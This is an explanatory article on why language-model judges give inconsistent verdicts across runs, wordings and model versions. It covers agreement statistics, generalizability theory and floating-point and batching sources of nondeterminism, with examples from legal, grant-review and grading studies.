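# Run-to-run inconsistency of AI model judgments that many people rely on

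## What varies, and who depends on it

Language models now score essays, review papers, check facts and settle disputes. A model doing such work is a *judge*, and the score, label, ranking or decision it returns on one request is a *verdict*. The same judge can return different verdicts on the same case. Often many people, institutions or programs use one *shared judge*, and two of these *consumers* can get opposite verdicts on the same case.

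*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) includes a free-speech dispute from Colorado. A state statute barred the release of names and addresses from certain criminal justice records to anyone who planned to use them for direct solicitation. Three people who had been mailing advertisements to people facing traffic and alcohol charges refused to sign a statement promising not to solicit, lost access to the records, and sued. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a language model condense the court's opinion into a 619-word question, with new names and the best arguments for each side. They then sent the same text 20 times to each of three other models and asked which side should win. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of the 20 runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 11, and Google's Gemini 1.5 in 10. At that rate, two people who each asked GPT-4o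 once would get different winners almost half the time.

This is an extreme example. The researchers printed it because all three models split on it, as did the appeals judges who heard the real case, two to one. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the study found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. The Colorado question depends largely on whether the restriction goes further than the state's interest requires, and a competent lawyer could argue either side. The three models date from 2024, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the later Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed its verdicts on identical inputs, with the version and settings fixed.

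### How a model produces a verdict

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

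A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) describes dividing each raw score *z* by the temperature *T*, exponentiating the results, and dividing each by their total.

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a judge has to answer "Yes" or "No", their raw scores are 2 and 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a 73% chance. At 0.2, the gap between the scores is multiplied by five, and the chance rises above 99%. At 1.4, it falls to 67%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token.

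Here *p* is the chance that one request returns "yes". In the toy case, *p* is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, so each verdict is like one toss of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time.

Many judges write out some reasoning before the verdict, and then most of the randomness comes in earlier. An early token tips a sentence one way, the sentence shapes the next paragraph, and by the time the model reaches the verdict the text has all but settled it. Formally, *p* is an average over every line of reasoning *r* the model might write:

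*p* = Σᵣ P(*r*) × P(yes | *r*)

Suppose 60% of the analyses a model might write on the Colorado question conclude that the restriction is narrow enough, and the verdict follows the analysis 99% of the time. The chance of a verdict for the state is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or just under 0.6. Any single answer reads as a firm argument whose verdict is nearly certain, so someone who sees only that answer can't tell that about four runs in ten would go against the state.

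So a consumer cannot determine *p* from one answer. Some services return the probability of each token, which is enough when the verdict comes first, but when the model reasons before its verdict, the final token's probability depends on the reasoning in that run. OpenAI may not return token probabilities for its reasoning models, which always work through a problem before answering, as an error message in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* shows. The practical method is to ask many times and count the verdicts. Twelve out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.6, though a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8 could plausibly produce that count.

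In most cases *p*, the chance of a given label, may be close to 0 or 1. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each and gave 91% of them the same label every time.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully prevent inconsistency, even though the likeliest token should be the same on every run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used that setting for every call in the Colorado example, and the answers still varied. Anthropic warns customers that identical inputs may still produce different outputs because of the infrastructure that serves the model. The setting is also becoming less available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, gives a range from 0 to 2, but according to the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer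 who tried 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error message allowing only the default of 1. Anthropic likewise rejects every value but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Users of such models can't turn off ordinary random sampling.

Developers have also used a *seed*, a number that makes a random process repeat itself. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and does not guarantee that it works. Even a seed that works gives only what Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call "fixed randomness". The user gets the same draw every time, even if it was an unlucky one, and learns nothing about what the other draws would have been.

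### Three kinds of change

The value of *p* belongs to a case taken together with the exact wording of the request, the model version and the settings.

*Rerun variation* occurs when the same model version gives a different verdict on an identical request. It can happen even when *p* stays the same, just as two tosses of the same coin can differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studies this under "nominally identical conditions". The conditions are only nominally identical because a customer can keep the text and settings fixed but can't control the provider's servers.

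*Wording variation* is change in the verdict when someone rephrases, reorders or reformats the request without altering its meaning. Here *p* itself can move, say from 0.6 to 0.8. Getting one answer to each of two wordings is not enough to detect such a shift, since the answers might have differed even if the wording had stayed the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, runs a judge under eight sets of instructions and also repeats each set unchanged, so that the change across sets can be compared with the change within one. Some of the sets alter the criteria, for instance by putting accuracy first. This arguably changes the question, in which case a different verdict is not an error.

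*Version drift* is change in verdicts when one model version replaces another. Providers replace versions often. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, Haiku 5.5 on October 7 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, and give November 30 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats such a replacement as a change of measuring instrument, which seems right. After a shutdown, however, nobody outside the provider can rerun a question on the old model to find out whether a new answer reflects the new version or only run-to-run variation.

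In ordinary use, the random draw, the wording of the question and the model version change together. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen, a researcher who put questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, warned that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently within a few months. If two lawyers ask a question six months apart, each in their own words, the draw and the wording will differ, and the version probably will too. If they get different answers, they can't tell from that alone which change was responsible.

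### A judge can be steady and wrong

All of this concerns *reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to, and a judge can be reliable without being valid.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write quality reports on 217 scientific papers that were retracted or otherwise suspect. None of the 6,510 reports, an average of 30 per paper, mentioned a retraction or a reliability concern. On whether a paper had a known problem, the model's judgment was almost perfectly consistent, with *p* at or very near 0, but wrong for every paper in the set.

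A second model may miss the same error. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models each described at least 82% of 161 high-profile retracted articles as not retracted, and they tended to miss the same ones. Their explanations often mentioned that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, reasoning that can produce the same wrong answer on every run.

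A judge can't be reliably correct unless it is consistent. If the right answer is "yes" and the judge says "yes" with probability *p* = 0.6, it misleads four in ten of the people who rely on it, however well the reasoning reads. This is why *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks a judge's consistency before comparing it with human raters. A judge that passes the consistency check still needs that comparison. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges on small edits that alter what a text claims, and found that they responded to the edits much less than their steadiness would suggest.

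Some cases also lack an agreed right answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme scored their models against the side that won in court, but acknowledged that nobody should expect accuracy near 100% on questions that divided the judges. For a dispute like the Colorado one, it is much easier to establish whether a model's answers are consistent than whether they are correct.

### Three ways of depending on a shared judge

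What a consumer sees of *p* depends on who makes the request and what happens to the answer.

Sometimes everyone relies on **one common verdict**, because someone asks the judge, stores the answer, and gives every consumer the stored copy. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which sued over the grant cancellations, has published a list of the evidence, including a spreadsheet by Justin Fox of DOGE. Fox submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The prompt, quoted in Fortune (2026), required an answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and then gave a brief explanation.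 Unless the model reasons out of view first, the first token it samples decides the verdict, and it then writes an explanation to fit. Judge Colleen McMahon eventually ruled against the government. SDNY Blog reports that the ruling found unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination and heavy reliance on ChatGPT for the rationales.

A shared verdict never shows disagreement between runs. A grant with a *p* of 0.55 and a grant with a *p* of 0.99 can both appear in a spreadsheet as "Yes." A fact-check label that a platform attaches to a post for all its readers also gives only the verdict, as does a model's ruling on who won a bet.

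**Separate verdicts.** Each user queries the model independently. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a hypothetical law firm where a partner asks two associates to research whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. Both use the firm's AI tool and return memos with opposite conclusions. According to the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People*, some courts now ask ChatGPT for help with how ordinary people understand words and actions. Two courts interpreting the same word would query it separately, probably with different phrasing, and could get different answers. The partner spots the conflict by reading both memos, but the courts might never compare answers.

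**A chosen verdict.** A party with a stake in the answer can ask repeatedly and show others only the verdict it likes. This takes little effort because OpenAI offers a setting that returns up to 128 answers to a single request. If the chance *p* of a "yes" is only 0.1, twenty tries have an 88% chance of producing at least one, and rewording the request or switching models gives the party more verdicts to choose from. The consumer then sees a genuine verdict from the judge but can't tell how many others the party discarded. An author could do this with a favorable review of a manuscript, or a company with a safety assessment of its product. Both examples are hypothetical, unlike the grants spreadsheet.

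One judge can be used in all three ways, even on one case. A grant holder who doubts a stored "Yes." can send the same prompt again and get a separate verdict. If the grant holder sends it twenty times and files the only "No." with an appeal, the appeal rests on a chosen verdict. The model and the prompt are the same each time, and how much the variation harms the people relying on the verdict depends on what they need it for.

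## Measuring agreement between repeated judgments

Two examiners who mark the same essays will disagree on some of them, and researchers who study human raters have several ways to measure this disagreement. The same methods work for a language model, with repeated runs in place of the examiners. Each method reduces a table of verdicts to a single number and so loses some information.

The simplest figure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases on which two runs return the same verdict. On a case where the judge has chance *p* of returning "yes", two runs agree with probability

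*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Raw agreement is 1 when *p* is 0 or 1, and 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. With more than two runs, it is usually calculated as the share of pairs of runs that agree. GPT-4o split 12 to 8 on the Colorado question, so 96 of the 190 pairs disagree and raw agreement is 0.49. Averaged over many cases, raw agreement is how often two consumers who ask the judge separately will get the same answer.

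Raw agreement can look impressive when one label is much more common than the other. In their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give the example of two people who each label 95% of the remarks in a dialogue as statements and 5% as requests for information. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 90.5% of the remarks (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

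### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's *kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *A*ₑ, from the observed agreement, *A*ₒ, and divides the result by 1 − *A*ₑ, the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose a judge grades the same 100 cases pass or fail twice. Both runs pass 85 cases, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10, with each run passing five that the other fails. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each run passes 90% of the cases, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

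Now suppose the batch contains more bad cases. Both runs pass 45, both fail 45, and they again disagree on 10, with each run passing five that the other fails. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

The judge gave conflicting verdicts on ten cases in each batch, so two consumers who asked about the same random case would get different verdicts 10% of the time. But a case that fails on one run fails on the other only half the time in the mostly passing batch, compared with 90% of the time in the balanced batch. A moderator who acts only on failures therefore has good reason not to rely on the 0.90 agreement rate alone.

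For reruns of one judge, kappa also has a direct reading in terms of *p*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, splits the variance of yes-or-no results into a part that comes from real differences in *p* and a part that comes from the random draw. Applied to reruns, with *p̄* as the average of *p* over all cases, the split is

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = variance of *p* across cases + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

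Given enough cases, kappa is the share of the total variance in judgments that comes from differences between cases. In the mostly passing batch, the total variance is 0.09, with 0.04 from differences between cases and 0.05 from randomness between runs. In the balanced batch, the total is 0.25, with 0.20 from differences between cases and 0.05 from randomness between runs. The judge is equally noisy in both batches, but kappa is higher in the balanced batch because its cases differ more from one another.

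Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human labels. On one benchmark, they found raw agreement of about 0.85 and a kappa of about 0.48. They left ties out of the raw figure, which probably explains part of the gap.

Kappa is undefined when every verdict is the same, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. ChatGPT's reports on the suspect papers all missed the problem, so their raw agreement on that point is perfect but their kappa is undefined. Studies of safety judges come close to this, since on some questions almost every answer is "no". For that reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures, which seems the right practice in general.

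A low kappa also doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts before and after a rewrite of the policy they apply. It shows that a judge whose verdicts vary a lot between reruns can get a low kappa even if the rewrite made no difference. The study's main measure is instead the rate at which verdicts flip after the rewrite, minus the baseline rate from rerun variation. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to the rewrite by that measure, but its kappa was only moderate.

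An agreement figure can itself change from run to run, so a single comparison may be unrepresentative. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three models judge the same answers 100 times, changing only the random seed, and calculated the agreement among the three each time. Half of the results fell between 0.395 and 0.469, but the lowest was 0.167 and the highest was 1.

### More runs, scores and rankings

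Cohen's kappa compares two runs and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of runs, allows for missing verdicts, and can treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts paired at random from the whole pool. For plain labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the squared difference. On the mostly passing batch above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

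Alpha depends on the distance used. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with 7 of the 48 values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if as ranks and 0.849 if as numbers. A report that gives an alpha for a judge's scores without naming the distance omits a choice that can change the result by about 0.1. Like kappa, alpha also depends on the mix of cases, and it does not separate the sources of disagreement.

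*Rank correlation* suits a judge whose job is to put cases in order. Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between a case's positions in two rankings of *n* cases. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of cases that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*D*). Without ties, the formulas are

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2]

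If a second run swaps the top two of five essays and changes nothing else, Spearman's rank correlation between the runs is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8. With 100 essays, the same swap leaves both above 0.999, though it would still change who wins a single prize. Rank correlation also does not detect *severity*, a judge's tendency to score everything lower or higher than a reference does. If the second run takes ten points off every essay, the correlation stays at 1, but any number of essays may drop below the pass mark. A judge that compares cases two at a time may not produce a ranking at all, since it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

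For numerical scores, the most concrete measure is the *within-item standard deviation*, the spread of repeated scores on one case. For *R* runs with scores *x*ᵣ and mean *x̄*, it is

*s* = √[ Σ(*x*ᵣ − *x̄*)² / (*R* − 1) ]

Five runs that give an essay 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 have a standard deviation of 0.71. The difference between the scores two consumers get from separate runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or one point. An essay's standard deviation is easy to explain to a teacher, and unlike kappa, it doesn't change when someone adds easier essays, as long as its own scores stay the same. But a judge that gives every essay a 7 regardless of quality has a standard deviation of 0, the best possible value. The average standard deviation over many essays can also be low even if the scores for a few of them vary widely.

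### Bias and noise

All these measures leave out the right answer. In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein connect disagreement to error with an identity from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

*Bias* is the average error, and *noise* is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Say an essay deserves 70 and four runs give it 62, 64, 66 and 68. The average is 65, so the bias is −5 and its square is 25. The scores lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from their own average, so the squared noise is 5. The mean squared error is the average of 64, 36, 16 and 4, which is 30, the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. Removing all the noise would only reduce it to 25.

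Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein then divide the noise among human judges. *Level noise* comes from differences in overall severity, as when one magistrate gives longer sentences than another across the board. *Pattern noise* comes from differences over particular cases, as when a usually lenient magistrate is hard on shoplifters. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but it is easy to separate in a model, which anyone can ask again without its remembering the earlier answer. The squares add:

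noise² = level² + pattern² + occasion²

For language models, level noise corresponds to some versions judging more severely than others, pattern noise to versions disagreeing about particular cases, and occasion noise to the same version giving different judgments when rerun. Different wordings can also produce level and pattern noise, as different versions do.

In a courthouse, defendants draw different magistrates, so differences between magistrates show up as noise. But if every consumer uses the same model version, its severity and quirks affect all of them alike. These then count as bias, and comparing that version's verdicts with each other won't reveal them. They show up as variation only when someone tries a second version or the provider replaces the first.

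### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how large each kind of noise is and then predicts how much a given plan of repeated questions would reduce it. The starting point is to write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + case + version + version-by-case + rerun

The case term is how far this case lies above or below the average, which is what a consumer wants to know. The version term is how harshly the version judges on average. The version-by-case term is how much harsher or more lenient the version is on this case than it usually is, and the rerun term is chance variation from one run to the next.

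The next step is to have several versions score the same cases, with each version scoring each case at least twice. The variance of repeated scores from one version on one case estimates the rerun component. If versions disagree about a case by more than their differences in severity and the rerun component would explain, the excess estimates the version-by-case component. The spread of the versions' averages gives the version component, and the spread of the cases' averages gives the case component, once the contributions of the other sources are subtracted from each. As the Stanford chapter explains, a single run per version and case is not enough to separate the version-by-case component from the rerun component.

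Suppose, with invented figures, that the components come out as follows: case 0.60, version 0.15, version-by-case 0.10 and rerun 0.15. They add up to 1. *Dependability*, written Φ, is the case component's share of the variance in the score that a consumer finally uses. If that score is an average over *V* versions with *R* runs each, then

Φ = case / [case + version/*V* + version-by-case/*V* + rerun/(*V* × *R*)]

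For one call, Φ is 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.60. Ten reruns of one version cut the rerun component to 0.015 but leave the version component at 0.25, so Φ is 0.60 / 0.865, or about 0.69. More reruns of that version could raise Φ to at most about 0.71. Spreading the ten calls over several versions reduces both the version and rerun components.

| Plan | Calls per case | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One version, once | 1 | 0.60 |
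| One version, ten times | 10 | 0.69 |
| Five versions, twice each | 10 | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, once each | 10 | 0.94 |

Someone who only wants to rank the cases can drop the version term, because a version's severity shifts every case by the same amount. Ten reruns of one version then score 0.84.

These figures also show how a rerun test can mislead. A team that tests only one version can't tell how severe that version is, and will mistake its particular opinions for facts about the cases. With the same components, the team would calculate a reliability of 0.70 / 0.85, or 0.82, for a single call and 0.98 for an average of ten. Both numbers correctly measure how well that version agrees with itself, but they are little help in predicting whether the verdict would stay the same under a different version.

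Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the same gap on a larger scale with simulated data. In the simulation, three models each score 120 learners' written requests five times under each of four prompt wordings. Alpha across the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 within any one combination of model and wording, but the dependability of a single call was 0.67. Five runs of one combination raised it to 0.71, and one run of each of the twelve combinations raised it to 0.90. Kishore chose the components that generated the scores, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about any real model.

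*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a similar analysis to real verdicts. Three models judged whether 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and judges' disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Rerun noise contributed less than 0.5%, but only because the score was averaged over so many responses. For a single response, it was one of the larger components. Someone who needs a verdict on one response therefore can't ignore rerun variation, even though it is almost negligible when comparing two AI products on their average safety scores.

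The figure of 0.90 for five versions assumes that they are a random sample from all the versions a consumer would accept, with effects independent of one another. Real versions often share training data, and successive versions from one provider share much else. If half of the 0.25 attributed to the versions comes from errors they all share, averaging doesn't reduce that half, and the true dependability of five versions asked twice each is 0.60 / 0.765, or about 0.78. A study of those five versions wouldn't detect the problem, because an error that every version makes on a case looks like a property of the case. The tendency of the three models to miss the same retracted articles suggests that shared errors are a practical concern.

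Sampling few versions also makes estimates imprecise. Kishore's estimate of the variance due to model severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, because it used only three models. Messing instead treats the models as fixed, arguing that people choose their judges deliberately. That is reasonable for a team committed to a particular panel, but less so for a consumer whose provider will retire the current version within a year or two.

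### The cases matter as much as the judge

Kappa, alpha and dependability all measure noise relative to the differences between cases, so they can change when the cases change, even if the judge does not. In the invented example, a batch of more similar cases might have a case component of 0.15 rather than 0.60, which would lower the dependability of one call from 0.60 to 0.27.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a checklist's internal consistency can be nearly the same with or without judging errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu calculated a standard coefficient of how closely results on the items were related. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68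 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. When such a statistic is calculated from one judge working under one set of instructions, there is nothing to compare the judge with. To learn about the judge, a team needs correct verdicts or has to vary the instructions or the judge.

Test designers use *item response theory* to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Applied to repeated judgments, it tries to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the cases. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the simplest form to models as graders, where the chance of a correct grade depends on the grader's ability minus the difficulty of the response. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a version for rating scales, in which each case *j* has an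 underlying quality θⱼ. Each wording *w* of the instructions has a set of thresholds β, one for each step up the scale, and a value *a* for how sharply it separates good cases from bad.

P(score of at least *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*_w(θⱼ − β_wk)])

A case exactly on the threshold for a 4 has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or more, which is why borderline cases flip between runs. With a sharpness of 2, a case one unit above the threshold has an 88% chance. If a new wording raises the threshold by half a unit, that chance drops to 73%. Fitting the model to many scores shows whether a rewording has made the judge harsher (a higher threshold) or only less consistent (lower sharpness). The study found that none of the seven judges was reliable in every setting, and that more detailed instructions helped those that were sensitive to wording.

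It also treated a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability, too, depends on how varied the cases are. The objection seems sound, because a capable judge could fail the test on a batch of nearly identical essays.

### Where 0.8 comes from

Many researchers treat reliability as acceptable at 0.8 or above and tolerable from 0.67. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta traced this rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff had observed that when coders' reliability fell below 0.8, correlations between the things they coded tended not to reach significance. His remark concerned alpha and one particular use of the data, but computational linguists later applied it to kappa and to quite different uses.

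Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule by simulation. They corrupted a set of correct labels, trained a neural network on the result, and compared its predictions with both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even from labels with a very low kappa. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned that bias too, so testing it against the corrupted labels overstated its performance. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. By the same logic, for a team that trains a system on a judge's verdicts, variation between reruns is less of a risk than a judge version's consistent biases, which a rerun test counts as perfect agreement.

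Psychologists have their own threshold, 0.70, which they usually credit to Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, found that Nunnally had offered 0.70 only for the early stages of research. Nunnally considered 0.80 adequate for basic research, which is concerned with averages and correlations. He set a minimum of 0.90 for important decisions that depend on one person's score, and called 0.95 desirable.

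A short calculation shows why individual decisions need so much more. The typical error in one score, known as the *standard error of measurement*, is

SEM = (standard deviation of the scores) × √(1 − reliability)

If essay scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, the typical error is 4.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an essay whose long-run average is ten points above the pass mark fails about 1% of the time, and one whose average is two points above fails about a third of the time. Raising the reliability to 0.95 reduces the typical error to 2.2 points, but the second essay still fails on nearly one run in five.

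## Why an identical request can return a different verdict

The most common cause is deliberate random sampling, which many current models don't let users turn off. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each one model accessed through one service, on checking public medical device documents against regulatory requirements. Eight rejected a temperature of 0, the setting meant to turn off random sampling, and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. DeepSeek's reasoning model also ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that this model, given the same prompt twice at a temperature of 0, reached the same answer by two different derivations.

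In one request, Suzuki asked whether a study of a blood glucose meter had tested at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on one day, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two definite answers were based on different experiments in the same document.

Random sampling can't explain every changed label, though. The other two deployments ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0 with no reasoning beforehand, and one of them still changed its label on 4 of 70 requests.

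### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits for most numbers and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and repeats this twice, for a total of 1000. If it adds the three small numbers first, it gets 12, then 1012, which it rounds to 1010.

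Language models often compute in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives a total of 1, because the sum rounds back down to 1 after each small number is added. A 32-bit format gives the same total in both orders.

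A model calculates a token's raw score from many long sums, so the score's last digits depend on the order of addition. This can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, but not when one is well ahead of the rest. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At a temperature of 0, the first run produced "know" and the second produced "have".

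Researchers ran four small models at a temperature of 0 on 12 setups that differed in the type of GPU (the processor that runs the model), the number of GPUs and the number of requests handled together. In bfloat16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model produced texts that diverged on all 30 problems from a mathematics competition, after 46 tokens on average. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, which is fewer than three of the 30 problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the texts diverged.

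The conference version, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes the same remedy, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32. This uses 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged in the researchers' test. Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, but the order of addition can still change.

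### Other people's requests change the order

Rounding makes results vary only when something changes the order in which the numbers are added, because the same numbers added in the same order always round the same way.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that run-to-run differences mostly don't come from a GPU adding up its parallel cores' results in whatever order they finish. That is a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give. In the article, He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time, even though the cores were working in parallel. Some GPU operations do add results in finishing order, but the calculation that produces a token rarely needs them. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for a popular program that serves models,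 implies one exception in the code for a type of small add-on that customizes a model.

The order of addition usually changes because of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. For each operation, the server runs a small GPU program called a *kernel*, and the fastest way to run it depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but in a small one this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and then adds the partial results.

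In the three-digit example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1000. If two cores add two numbers each, one gets 1000 and the other gets 8, and their sum rounds to 1010. Each method gives the same result every time. If every customer sent the same requests at the same moments, the server would produce the same outputs again. But each customer controls only their own request, and everyone else's traffic helps determine how the server does the arithmetic. At a temperature of 0, *p* is therefore the share of server conditions under which the judge returns "yes".

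Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the effect of load alone. They gave two models 1,319 grade-school math problems at temperature 0 using a serving program called SGLang, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the changed answers.

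Caching can also change the order in which a server adds numbers. Servers often keep their work on the beginning of a prompt in case another request starts the same way. Whether the server has stored that work can affect how it groups the remaining sums, even when the text of the request is identical.

### How one token changes a conclusion

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical effects change a token's probability most when it is in the middle range and very little when it is near 0 or 1. A judge that answers with a single word should therefore flip only on close cases. A judge that writes a long analysis first has many more chances to reach a near tie between tokens, even when the verdict itself is not close.

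Most of these switches are harmless, such as "that" in place of "the". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a *forking token* if replacing it substantially changes the distribution of final outcomes. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from a math problem about a birthday. When the model followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma, it left the birthday host out of the count and got the wrong answer, but when it wrote "invited" instead, it included the host and got the right one. The researchers caused this switch by altering the model's internal calculations, but a rounding difference could do the same wherever two such tokens were nearly tied.

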